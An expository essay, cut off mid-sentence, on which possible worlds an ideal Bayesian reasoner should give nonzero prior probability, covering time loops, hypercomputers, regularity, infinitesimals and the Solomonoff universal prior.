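# Which strange worlds an ideal Bayesian reasoner must allow for, from time loops to uncomputable physics

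## The question and the ideas it rests on

Bayesian epistemology is the study of how a reasoner should divide its confidence among rival hypotheses about the world, and how it should shift that confidence as evidence comes in. Each hypothesis describes one way the world might be, and the full set is the reasoner's hypothesis space. If the true hypothesis is missing from that space, no amount of evidence will lead the reasoner to it. Choosing the space becomes very hard when it is supposed to include every kind of world that could turn out to be real.

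Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, set this problem as an exercise in *Causal Universes* (2012), an essay in a series on epistemology for LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning. He asked readers to suppose they had to give a nonzero probability to any way things could conceivably turn out, and to "enumerate all the hypotheses a superintelligent AI should ever be able to arrive at". The list had to include worlds with hypercomputers, which can compute something no ordinary computer could, however large or fast. It also had to include worlds with stable time loops, in which a chain of events influences its own past without changing it, and worlds with even stranger features.

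Yudkowsky also posted the exercise in a comment below the essay, where readers could reply with their answers. There he asked for all the "coherently-thinkable" worlds and mentioned time loops but not hypercomputers. The essay's present text is broader. It no longer explicitly limits the worlds to coherently thinkable ones, although a warning elsewhere in the essay sets a similar limit. It also includes hypercomputers, so a catalogue of everything an ordinary computer could simulate is no longer obviously enough.

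The exercise grew out of a question Yudkowsky (2012) had asked the month before in *The Fabric of Real Things*: what rule would restrict beliefs to meaningful statements without excluding in advance anything that could be true? He proposed that a universe is a connected fabric of causes and effects, and that a statement has meaning if it concerns something one can reach from oneself by tracing causal links. Time loops test this proposal because they seem easy to describe but do not fit the fabric.

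### Bayes's rule

A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before any evidence. A likelihood is the probability that the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the second term an unfortunate choice that is now unavoidable: a likelihood measures how well a hypothesis predicts the data, which is a different thing from how likely the hypothesis is. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence E, Bayes's rule reads

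P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. In words, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the ratio of the likelihoods.

Yudkowsky (2016) works through a medical case in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 : 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3 : 1. After a positive test, the odds are 3 : 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, another positive result would triple the odds again, to 9 : 4, or about 69%.

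People who disagree about priors can often agree about likelihoods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. When they do, any disagreement over what an experiment proved comes from their priors. In Yudkowsky's exercise, a hypothesis that starts at zero probability stays there, because Bayes' rule only multiplies. Every hypothesis on his list must also come with likelihoods, because a Bayesian reasoner can't use a description of a strange world until it implies how probable the possible observations are.

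### Turing machines and the halting problem

To say what a computer can and cannot do, we need an exact definition of a computer. The usual one goes back to a paper that the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a Turing machine as having a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At every step the machine scans one square. Its state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. A machine with two states and four rules can print 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Turing also constructed a universal machine, which can carry out the rules of any other Turing machine when they are written on its tape.

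A Turing machine has an endless tape and no time limit so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because memory or time ran out. A proof that no Turing machine can do something is therefore a very strong result. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything a definite step-by-step procedure can. The thesis covers only procedures, so it leaves open whether nature contains a process that can compute more than they can, as a hypercomputer would.

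A world with continuous quantities can still be computable. A Turing machine computes a real number such as π if it can approximate the number to any desired precision. Likewise, a world is computable if a Turing machine can compute, to any desired precision, either its history (the complete record of everything that happens in it) or the probabilities of its possible histories.

The best-known task that no Turing machine can do is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the standard proof. If some program could always determine this, a programmer could use it as part of a new program, q. Given the text of any program p, q checks whether p would halt with its own text as input. If p would halt, q loops forever, and if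 p would run forever, q halts. When q is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so no program can solve the halting problem.

Stephen Kleene gave the familiar version of this proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958, though textbooks usually credit the proof to Turing. Hamkins and Nenu found nothing like it in Turing's 1936 paper, where the machines are meant to run forever and the word "halt" never occurs. Turing did prove that related problems are undecidable. One of these, determining whether a program will ever print a given symbol, is exactly as hard as the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

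No single program can determine whether every program halts, but many individual cases can be settled. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, and mathematicians can prove that many other programs never halt. A halting oracle, the standard example of a hypercomputer, is an imagined device that settles every case. The proof does not show that such a device is contradictory, provided that it is not itself a program. The proof also applies one level up, showing that no program with access to a halting oracle can decide halting for all programs of that kind.

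### Causal models

A causal model consists of variables and statements about which variables directly influence which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the setting of the knob (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, the flame determines how well it cooks, from 0 for raw to 3 for well done. One can draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The graph is directed, because arrows have a direction, and acyclic, because no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

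In an acyclic model, the outside settings uniquely determine everything else. If someone connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the three equations, solved in order, give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. The arrows can also represent probabilities. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* (Yudkowsky, 2012) gives the example of a burglar alarm that either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off. A model of this kind would give the chance of an alarm in each case.

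Suppose now that someone rigs the grill so that the cooked meat turns the knob, and the knob's setting equals the degree to which the meat is done. The graph now has a cycle, so there is no first equation. The equations still make sense together, but with the gas connected, the igniter pressed and the meat on, any of the four settings satisfies them. If the knob's setting instead equals 3 minus the degree of cooking, no setting satisfies the equations. A set of equations with a cycle may have one solution, several or none, and we have to consider the equations together to find out which.

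### Causal and logical universes

*Causal Universes* centers on the contrast between causal and logical universes. A computer could work out a causal universe in order, computing each state from the states just before it by local rules that run in one direction. A logical universe has only rules that relate the parts of a history to one another, and its possible histories are those that satisfy all the rules at once.

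Yudkowsky's example of the second kind is the world of J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels. Ordinary magic fits a causal account, since a wand that lifts a rock is a cause with an effect. The difficulty is the Time-Turner, an hourglass that takes its wearer back one hour per turn into a past that nobody can change. A device that did change the past would be easy to simulate. The computer would save the state of the world every nanosecond, and when someone left at 9 p.m. for 8 p.m., it would reload the 8 p.m. state, insert the traveller and continue from there. The computation would always run forward, even when time inside the world went back. With a Time-Turner there is only one history, and the traveller who appears at 8 p.m. comes from the 9 p.m. that follows. The state of the world at 8 therefore depends on the traveller, who depends on the state at 9, which depends on the state at 8.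 Yudkowsky concluded that such a world has no causal graph, though it can have a clear logical description, and he illustrated this with a small grid world whose rules include a trip through time.

A reader commenting on *Causal Universes* disputed the first half of this. A graph without cycles can represent a procedure that searches all possible universes and selects a self-consistent one, if the moment of the traveller's arrival receives arrows from the whole space of later universes. On this view, a time-loop world lacks locality, the property that each event depends directly on only a few others. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but the graph's order is that of the search, and the world's inhabitants would find no trace of it in their own physics. Yudkowsky remarked in the same discussion that a Turing machine can compute a discrete universe with self-consistent Time-Turners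 in finitely many steps. Being logical and being uncomputable are therefore separate properties, since a world with a time loop can fall outside the causal class and still be computable, while a halting oracle makes a world uncomputable whether or not it contains loops.

A logical universe does not need time travel, either. Physicists state most of their laws as differential equations, and a commenter on *The Fabric of Real Things* distinguished two kinds. Equations for change over time are generally hyperbolic, which means that what happens at a point depends only on its close surroundings a moment earlier. In an elliptic equation, a change at one place on the boundary alters the solution everywhere at once. A universe with only elliptic laws would have definite solutions but no useful causal graph, and the commenter doubted that it could contain agents or any notion of time.

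Our universe looks causal, and Yudkowsky took this as a hint that perhaps nothing can be real, or at least conscious, unless it is made of causes and effects. Logical universes appear to vastly outnumber causal ones, so if every consistent mathematical structure were real, finding ourselves in a causal one would be some evidence for this idea. A reader replied that this may be a selection effect, because intelligence is useful only where events are predictable, so observers would find themselves in causal worlds whatever else existed. If the reply is right, the fact that our universe looks causal is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's idea.

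### A list too narrow, a list too broad

Yudkowsky did not base the list on that hint, because such assumptions have often turned out to be wrong. Suppose someone had decided that the world must be a discrete causal graph with finitely many nodes. They would have no hypothesis for the standard model of particle physics, which treats space as continuous and assigns complex numbers to uncountably many points. They might still predict well, since a fine enough grid might closely approximate continuous physics, but they could never come to believe the right theory.

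The opposite mistake is to allow contradictions. Yudkowsky's example is a collection of axioms with no models, where a model, in the logician's sense, is a structure in which all the axioms hold. No world could satisfy such axioms, so any probability assigned to one is wasted. But no program can sort every finite set of axioms into consistent and inconsistent. This follows because Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proved, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that no general procedure decides whether a statement is derivable in first-order logic, the standard formal language for axioms. A program can reject a set once it finds a contradiction, but it will never determine whether some of the remaining sets are consistent.

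Leaving a possible world off the list is worse than including an impossible one, because no evidence can later raise the missing world's probability above zero, whereas an impossible world only uses up some probability. This favours a generous list. In *Causal Reference*, Yudkowsky (2012) had already reasoned this way about universes with several causal tiers, in which some particles affect us but nothing we do affects them. He thought it premature to give such universes zero probability, partly because we can imagine experiences that would convince us that such particles exist.

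### Which reasoner the question is about

Some readers discussing the essay misunderstood each other because they had different reasoners in mind. One assumed the AI was a program on an ordinary computer. He argued that such a program can only use models it can compute, so a hypothesis about a halting oracle would be useless to it, because it could never tell a real oracle from a finite device too large for it to exhaust. Another reader replied that the AI might exist in a universe with oracles, and might have one built in. After several exchanges, the second reader realized that they were answering different questions, and the first agreed.

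Yudkowsky's wording can be read as asking two questions. The first is which hypotheses an ideal reasoner should entertain. The ideal may itself be uncomputable, and the answer then depends on what could be true and what evidence could bear on it. The second is which hypotheses a programmer can now build a machine to entertain, given the limits of Turing machines. The word "should" suggests the first question, while "superintelligent AI" suggests the second because somebody has to build it. A proof that no program can compute a hypothesis's predictions is a strong reason to exclude that hypothesis under the second question, but it doesn't settle whether to include it under the first.

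## Why a zero prior is permanent, and why some worlds must have one

Because Bayes's rule only multiplies, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. This holds on one condition, which shows when we write the rule for a single hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The evidence must itself have a probability above zero, since otherwise the formula divides by zero.

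Evidence can overcome a very small prior, but not a zero prior. Suppose a reasoner assigns a prior of 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, to the hypothesis that a certain box receives messages from the future through a stable time loop. Every evening the box prints the result of a coin toss due the next morning. The printed result is always right if the hypothesis is true, and right half the time if the box prints at random. Each correct result therefore doubles the odds of the time loop against chance, which is one bit of evidence. Since 10²⁰ is about 2 to the power of 66.4, a run of 67 correct results brings the odds to about 3 : 2 in favour of the time loop. A reasoner who began at zero would still be at zero after a million correct results. In practice, trickery would explain the results just as well and has a much higher prior, so an experimenter would first have to gather enough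 further evidence to rule it out.

*0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the same point using the logarithm of the odds. On that scale evidence adds instead of multiplying, and the distance between two degrees of confidence is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ is 66.4 bits below even odds, while zero is infinitely far below. Yudkowsky proposed that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities. He admitted that this would upset probability theorists, who would have to rederive the theorems that depend on the probabilities of all possibilities summing to 1.

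### The case for regularity

In philosophy, regularity is the requirement that every possible hypothesis have a probability above zero. The British statistician Dennis Lindley called nearly the same advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Lindley recommended keeping a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, because someone who gave that a probability of zero would not change their mind even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

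In "A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance" (1980), the philosopher David Lewis made regularity a condition of being reasonable. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, quotes his reason, which is that someone who violated regularity and then learned by Bayes's rule would "stubbornly refuse to believe" certain propositions whatever the evidence. Lewis also wanted a reasoner to be able to update on anything that might turn out to be true, which the formula above does not allow when P(E) is zero. The philosopher Brian Skyrms added an argument about betting. Someone who gives a hypothesis probability zero should regard zero dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the hypothesis is true. By giving such tickets away, they would risk a loss with no chance of gain.

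Easwaran rejects all three arguments. On conditional probability, he points to Karl Popper's axioms, which treat P(H | E) as a basic quantity, not as a ratio, and so define it even when P(E) is zero. On the bet, he replies that an expected value of exactly zero need not make a bet fair, because the fact that the seller can only lose breaks the tie. On stubbornness, he argues that if evidence of probability zero can turn up, then under axioms like Popper's it can raise a hypothesis's probability above zero, and if such evidence can never turn up, staying at zero is not stubborn.

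The dilemma is convincing for the exact value of a continuous quantity, which no measurement could single out, but less convincing for the box. Sixty-seven correct printouts are ordinary evidence. They have a positive probability even if the box prints at random, and they would sway anyone whose prior was 10⁻²⁰. A reasoner whose prior is zero has to ignore them, and Lewis's complaint seems right about that reasoner. So there is a good case for regularity wherever a finite amount of ordinary evidence could support a hypothesis. But no prior can be regular over every set of hypotheses.

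### How many hypotheses can be above zero

Suppose that the hypotheses exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Then fewer than n of them can have a probability above 1/n, because n of them would together exceed 1. For example, at most one can be above 1/2, and at most two can be above 1/3. Any positive probability is above 1/n for some n, so we can list every hypothesis with a positive probability by starting with any above 1/2, then adding any others above 1/3, and so on. Each stage adds only finitely many, so every such hypothesis has a numbered place on the list. A set that can be listed this way is countable, so at most countably many exclusive hypotheses can have a positive probability.

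Many sets, such as the set of all endless sequences of heads and tails, are uncountable, meaning too big to list. Given any list of such sequences, we can construct one that differs from the first at the first toss, from the second at the second toss, and so on, so it appears nowhere on the list. The real numbers are uncountable for a similar reason. A reasoner who considers every endless sequence, or every real value of some quantity, must therefore give zero probability to all but countably many of them.

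A prior over a countably infinite set of worlds can be regular, since the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all positive and add up to 1. But it has to favour some worlds over others, because if infinitely many worlds each had the same positive probability, enough of them together would exceed 1. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) states the general result that ordinary real-valued chances cannot be regular if they treat infinitely many outcomes equally.

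### A constant that could have any real value

Zero probabilities of this kind do less harm than one might expect. Suppose physicists want to know the chance that a certain kind of particle decays within an hour. This chance is a constant of nature, and for all they know it could be any real number between 0 and 1. A uniform prior gives every interval a probability equal to its length, so the interval from 0.27 to 0.33 gets 6%. Each exact value gets zero, because it lies inside intervals as short as we like. Such a prior has a density, a curve whose area over an interval is that interval's probability.

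Now the physicists watch 1,000 particles, and 300 decay within the hour. Bayes's rule multiplies the density at each value p by the likelihood, which is proportional to p³⁰⁰(1 − p)⁷⁰⁰. The new curve has a tall peak at 0.3, and the interval from 0.27 to 0.33 has a probability of about 96%. The predicted chance that the next particle decays is 301/1002, or just over 30%. With more particles the peak narrows, and any interval around the true value, however short, eventually gets nearly all the probability, even though every exact value still has probability zero.

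A zero prior on an exact law would hinder a reasoner who wanted to believe it. The electric force between two charges falls off with distance raised to some power, and physicists believe this exponent is exactly 2. Easwaran mentions the philosopher Patrick Maher's claim that Henry Cavendish, who studied this force in the eighteenth century, in effect gave a minuscule probability to each exact value of the exponent. A reasoner with such a prior can become increasingly sure that the exponent is close to 2, but never that it is exactly 2.

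The remedy is to put a lump of probability on the exact value. Suppose the prior gives 1% to an exponent of exactly 2 and spreads the other 99% evenly from 1.5 to 2.5. If an experiment then shows that the exponent is within 0.02 of 2, that result had a probability of 100% under the exact law and 4% under the spread-out alternative. The likelihood ratio is 25, so the probability of the exact law rises from 1% to about 20%. If a later experiment narrows the margin to 0.0001, the total ratio becomes 5,000 and the probability rises to 98%. A prior can hold countably many such lumps, enough for every value that anyone could write down a rule for.

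### Positive probability and support

A value is in the support of a prior if every interval around it, however short, has a positive probability. With the uniform prior, 0.3 is in the support even though its probability is zero. If the physicists had spread their prior only from 0 to 0.5, a true value of 0.7 would have been outside the support, and the data would have driven them towards 0.5 and kept them there. For a constant like this one, they would fail to learn the true value because it was outside the support, not because its probability was zero.

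The idea carries over to whole histories if we count two histories as close when they agree on a long run of early observations. A history is then in the support of a prior if each of its finite opening stretches has a positive probability. For histories, however, being in the support is not enough for learning. A reasoner who is certain that a coin is fair and its tosses independent gives every finite run of heads and tails a positive probability, so every endless sequence is in the support. Yet after a million heads in a row, this reasoner still gives the next toss an even chance of heads. If the reasoner had instead given a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads, that hypothesis would have become more likely than not at the 67th toss.

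The same case shows that a hypothesis is different from a history. The hypothesis that the coin is fair can have a prior of 99%, even though it gives every endless sequence probability zero, as textbooks such as *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) explain. Elga (2003), in *Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature*, discusses the problem this creates for a theory of what makes something a law of nature. If good laws are those that fit history well, and fit is the chance they give to the whole of history, many rival systems of laws tie at zero. A Bayesian reasoner avoids this tie because it has always seen only a finite record, to which rival laws usually give different positive probabilities.

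### Infinitesimal probabilities

Lewis and Skyrms hoped to keep regularity by enlarging the set of numbers to include infinitesimals. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n, and no real number meets that condition. In the 1960s, the mathematician Abraham Robinson proved that there are larger number systems, the hyperreals, which contain infinitesimals and obey the same elementary rules of arithmetic as the real numbers. The countability limit doesn't apply to hyperreal probabilities, since its proof relied on every positive probability being above some 1/n. *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* (Howson, 2016) recounts how Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg showed in 1969 how to give every point between 0 and 1 the same infinitesimal probability while keeping the probability of each interval infinitely close to its ordinary value.

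Two papers develop the idea further. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) defines a probability as a ratio of two amounts of evidence, either of which may be infinite, partly to avoid giving both a possibility and a contradiction a probability of zero. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) works out an arithmetic for endless runs of heads. In this arithmetic, doubling the rate of tossing squares the infinitesimal probability of getting only heads, and getting either all heads or all tails is twice as probable as getting all heads.

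In *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* (2007), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that an endless run of heads must have probability zero, even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. He imagined a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss from the second onward lands heads.

1. All the tosses land heads only if the first does, which has a probability of 1/2, and all the later ones do too. The tosses are independent, so x = y/2.
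2. The tosses from the second onward are also an endless series of tosses of a fair coin, exactly like the whole series except that it starts a second later. The starting time should make no difference, so x = y.
3. Hence x = x/2. The only solution is x = 0, in the hyperreals as much as in the real numbers.

To support the second step, Williamson added another coin, exactly like the first, whose tosses begin when the first coin is tossed for the second time. The new coin's chance of landing heads forever should equal x, because only the starting time differs. It should also equal y, because from then on the two coins are tossed at the same times.

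Howson rejected the second step. In the standard model, an event is a set of complete sequences. The event "all heads" contains one sequence, while "all heads from the second toss onward" contains two, because the first toss could be heads or tails. A set with one member differs in structure from a set with two, so their probabilities need not be equal. Parker, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, answered that Williamson was comparing physical processes, not the sets that represent them. If the laws of nature are the same at all times, and chances depend only on the laws and the local circumstances, two processes that differ only in when they start should have the same chance.

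Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2016), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, argued that Williamson's equation x = y mistakenly compares numbers from two different models. In a model that counts from the first toss, x is half of y. One can also build a model that counts from the second toss, where the later series gets the probability that the whole series had in the first model. Parker denied that Williamson switches models, because the argument's premise is that similar events should have equal probabilities within a single model.

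Parker seems to be right about what Williamson meant, but this doesn't settle whether the premise is true. Howson accepted that with infinitesimals a shift in time can change a probability, and Benci and colleagues accept that regularity is in tension with symmetries of this kind. A similar conflict arises without endless tossing. If we mark a point on a circle and keep marking points one radian further around, forever, no two points coincide, because the circumference is an irrational number of radians. Rotating the whole set forward by one radian removes the starting point and no others. If rotation preserves probability, a dart that hits the circle at random is as likely to land in the set without the starting point as in the set with it, so its probability of hitting that point must be zero. Anyone who uses infinitesimals to keep regularity therefore has to give up the symmetry.

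### Why infinitesimals do not solve the problem

Easwaran also doubts that anyone could have a particular infinitesimal degree of belief. He assumes that a person's beliefs depend on physical facts and that real numbers can describe all physical quantities. Without the axiom of choice, standard set theory cannot prove that there is a function from real numbers to nonstandard hyperreals, so he concludes that such a function is too complex to connect a brain with its degrees of belief. His argument counts against infinitesimals for physical reasoners, but less clearly for an ideal one. Benci and colleagues agree that uncountably many of their probability functions may describe the same situation equally well, but they don't consider this a fatal problem.

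Alan Hájek's manuscript "Staying Regular?" introduced a different objection, based on the size of the set of possibilities. As Hofweber describes it in *Cardinality Arguments* (2014), infinitesimals only move the problem to larger infinities, where there are again too many possibilities for the available values. Pruss proved in *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2013) that if the set is large enough, no regular assignment exists, even with hyperreal values. Benci and colleagues reply that such proofs fix the number system in advance, whereas their theory builds it to suit the possibilities. That works when someone has already specified the possibilities, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky's exercise well, because there we are still trying to find the list of possible worlds.

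The most serious problem for a reasoner who wants to learn is that ordinary evidence leaves an infinitesimal prior infinitesimal. If E has an ordinary positive probability, then P(H | E) can be no greater than P(H)/P(E), which is infinitesimal whenever P(H) is. If a reasoner gives endless heads an infinitesimal probability, that probability doubles with each head it sees, but even after a trillion heads it is still below one in a googol. Easwaran concludes more generally that only evidence which itself had a minuscule probability can make a minuscule hypothesis credible. Infinitesimals do distinguish the possible from the impossible, but no finite amount of ordinary evidence can overcome the stubbornness that worried Lewis.

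### What the demand can mean

Yudkowsky asked for a nonzero probability for any way things could conceivably turn out. If this means every complete history separately, no real-valued prior can satisfy it, and infinitesimal values would not let the reasoner learn. On a weaker reading, the prior must give positive probability to every class of worlds that some finite record of observations would pick out. This puts every possible sequence of observations in the support. But the reasoner who is certain that the coin is fair meets this requirement for coin tosses and still learns nothing from a million heads.

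A more useful reading is that every world with a finite description should get a positive probability. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, so we can list them, shortest first, and give them positive weights that add up to 1, for example based on program length. If the language is rich enough, the list will include worlds with stable time loops or halting oracles. Such a prior also gives every distinguishable class a positive probability, because for any finite record we can describe a world that produces it, if necessary by copying the record into the description.

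Some worlds still get a prior of zero, such as one with a constant whose digits follow no rule that anyone could state. The reasoner can still learn about such a world through a broader hypothesis. "The constant is some number between 0 and 1, with a uniform density" is a short description, so it can have a positive prior, and within it the posterior will concentrate around the true value as data accumulate, as it did for the decaying particles. A reasoner could also reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. Which worlds get their own positive prior depends on the language we write the descriptions in.

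## Listing worlds as computer programs

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed writing descriptions of possible worlds as computer programs. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) gave each string of symbols a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. According to its abstract, the paper contains few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, made the idea rigorous around 1970. The result is the universal prior, a natural first answer to Yudkowsky's exercise.

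### From observations to programs

We can write a reasoner's observations, in order, as one long string of 0s and 1s. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that any problem of learning from experience then becomes a problem of predicting how such a string continues. A hypothesis is a program that prints such a string. The program might simulate an entire world and print only what an observer at one place in it would see. Both the laws of that world and the instructions for finding the observer would then count toward the program's length.

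The program runs on a universal Turing machine that reads it one bit at a time, never goes back, and prints bits that it cannot erase. The machine may go on printing forever. For any data x, a program for x includes only the bits the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x. These programs are self-delimiting, meaning that none is the beginning of another. If one were, the machine would finish printing x before reading the extra bits of the longer program, so those bits would not be part of it.

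Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 3-bit program gets 1/8. This is the probability that a series of fair coin tosses, read as bits, begins with that program. If no program is the beginning of another, the tosses can begin with at most one program. The total weight is then the probability that they begin with any program, which cannot exceed 1. This result is called Kraft's inequality. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, illustrate it with a code in which 0 stands for a carrot, 10 for an apple and 11 for an orange, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If every string of bits counted as a separate program, the strings of each length would have a total weight of 1, so the total over all lengths would be infinite.

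The universal prior gives the data x the probability

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

This is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its input is random. Rathmanner and Hutter also derive the formula from an assumption that seems to favour no program. If every 1,000-bit tape is equally likely, a 10-bit program accounts for 2⁻¹⁰ of all the tapes, because it can be followed by any of 2⁹⁹⁰ endings that the machine never reads. An 11-bit program accounts for half that share. Which programs are short depends on the machine, but every universal machine can run the same worlds.

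### A machine with four programs

A toy machine with four programs shows how a reasoner using the prior learns. If the tape begins with 11, the machine runs forever without printing anything.

| Program | Output | Weight | Probability after 11 | Probability after 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1111111… | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 1010101… | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1101101… | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 101 | 1110000… | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

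Suppose the first two bits we observe are 11. They contradict the second program, so we strike it out. The other three have a total weight of 1/2, and dividing each weight by this total gives the new probabilities. The first and last programs both print 1 next, so the probability that the third bit is 1 is 3/4. If it is, we also strike out the third program, and the probability that the fourth bit is 1 becomes 2/3. If the fourth bit is also 1, only the first program remains.

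With a universal machine, the reasoner never reaches such certainty, because no matter how many 1s have arrived, some program prints exactly that many and then switches to 0s. Most such programs are long because they have to specify when to switch, so their combined weight is usually small.

### Worlds governed by chance

All these programs are deterministic, yet the universal prior also covers worlds with chance in them. A probability measure describes such a world by giving every finite string the probability that the observations begin with it. The empty string gets 1, and the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 add up to the probability of x. A reasoner who is unsure which of the measures μ₁, μ₂ and so on is correct can give them positive weights w₁, w₂ and so on and use the weighted average:

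ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

Bayes's rule updates the weights after each observation.

Deterministic programs can do the same. Suppose a 30-bit opening instruction makes the machine copy the rest of the tape to its output. Printing a particular string of n bits this way takes a program of 30 + n bits, which has a weight of 2⁻³⁰ × 2⁻ⁿ. The second factor is the probability that n tosses of a fair coin produce that string. Together, the programs that begin with this instruction therefore act as a single hypothesis that the observations are fair coin tosses, with a prior of 2⁻³⁰. Other opening instructions turn the random bits that follow into other kinds of chance process.

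The sum over programs and the weighted average describe the same priors. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a theorem that makes this exact if the average runs over a class somewhat wider than the computable measures.

### What a place on the list guarantees

Since no term in the weighted average is negative, the whole sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

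The mixture dominates each μᵢ, meaning that it gives every string x at least a fixed fraction wᵢ of the probability that μᵢ gives x.

Dominance limits how much worse the mixture can do than any predictor on the list. We can measure performance by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. In base 2, a predictor that gave the actual outcome probability 1/2 loses one bit, one that gave it 1/4 loses two, and one that was certain of it loses nothing. Sterkenburg's proof then takes three steps.

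1. Multiplying the probabilities that a predictor gives to each successive bit yields the probability it gives to the whole string. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss of μᵢ on x is −log₂ μᵢ(x), and that of the mixture is −log₂ ξ(x).
2. The mixture's extra loss is the difference between the two, which equals log₂ [μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)].
3. By dominance, μᵢ(x)/ξ(x) is at most 1/wᵢ. The extra loss is therefore at most −log₂ wᵢ.

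A predictor with a 200-bit program has a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the universal prior loses at most 200 bits more than that predictor on any sequence, however long. If the program predicts a million observations perfectly, the universal prior loses at most 200 bits on them, while someone who treats them as tosses of a fair coin loses a million. The universal prior loses at least one bit whenever it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 200 times. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves a related bound, which implies that the probabilities the universal prior gives to the wrong bits add up to at most 139 over all time.

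For the time-loop box of the last section, with its prior of 10⁻²⁰, the bound is 66.4 bits, the same as the evidence needed to reach even odds. A reasoner that gives a strange hypothesis a small weight loses little if the hypothesis turns out to be right, but this guarantee requires the weight to be above zero.

### Good predictions and true worlds

The bound holds wherever the observations come from. It compares predictors with one another, and Sterkenburg calls the property it establishes optimality. Reliability, by contrast, means that the predictions converge to the true probabilities. A mixture is reliable if the measure that generates the observations is on its list, in that its predictions then converge with probability 1 under that measure. To conclude that the universal prior is reliable in our world, we have to assume that our world is computable.

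Optimality resembles the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. He accepted that nobody could prove in advance that induction would work, but hoped to show that it would work if any method did. The bound comes close to this for log loss, though it does not guarantee that the mixture's predictions converge on every sequence where some listed predictor's do.

The distinction matters when the world is uncomputable. Suppose no program can compute the digits of the decay chance in the last section's example. The true measure is then missing from the list of computable ones. But the physicists' uniform prior leads to a simple rule, which predicts after k decays among n particles that the next one will decay with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). A short program can apply this rule, so the universal prior never does worse than the rule by more than a fixed number of bits. Hutter shows that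 the same holds for every computable predictor, even in an uncomputable environment.

If the observations were instead the answers of a halting oracle, the universal prior would still predict nearly as well as any computable predictor, but every computable predictor's loss would grow without limit.

### Putnam's argument

A reasoner that does nearly as well as every computable predictor would do nearly as well as any predictor we could program, but it cannot itself be computable. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument for this in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to construct an inductive logic that would fix how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Putnam set two conditions for an ideal version of such a method. It had to detect every computable pattern eventually, so that the probability it gave to the correct next observation would rise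 above one half and stay there. It also had to be computable, since an uncomputable rule would hardly count as a method.

No method can meet both conditions. Putnam's proof required slightly less than full computability, but Sterkenburg gives a simpler version in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence as follows.

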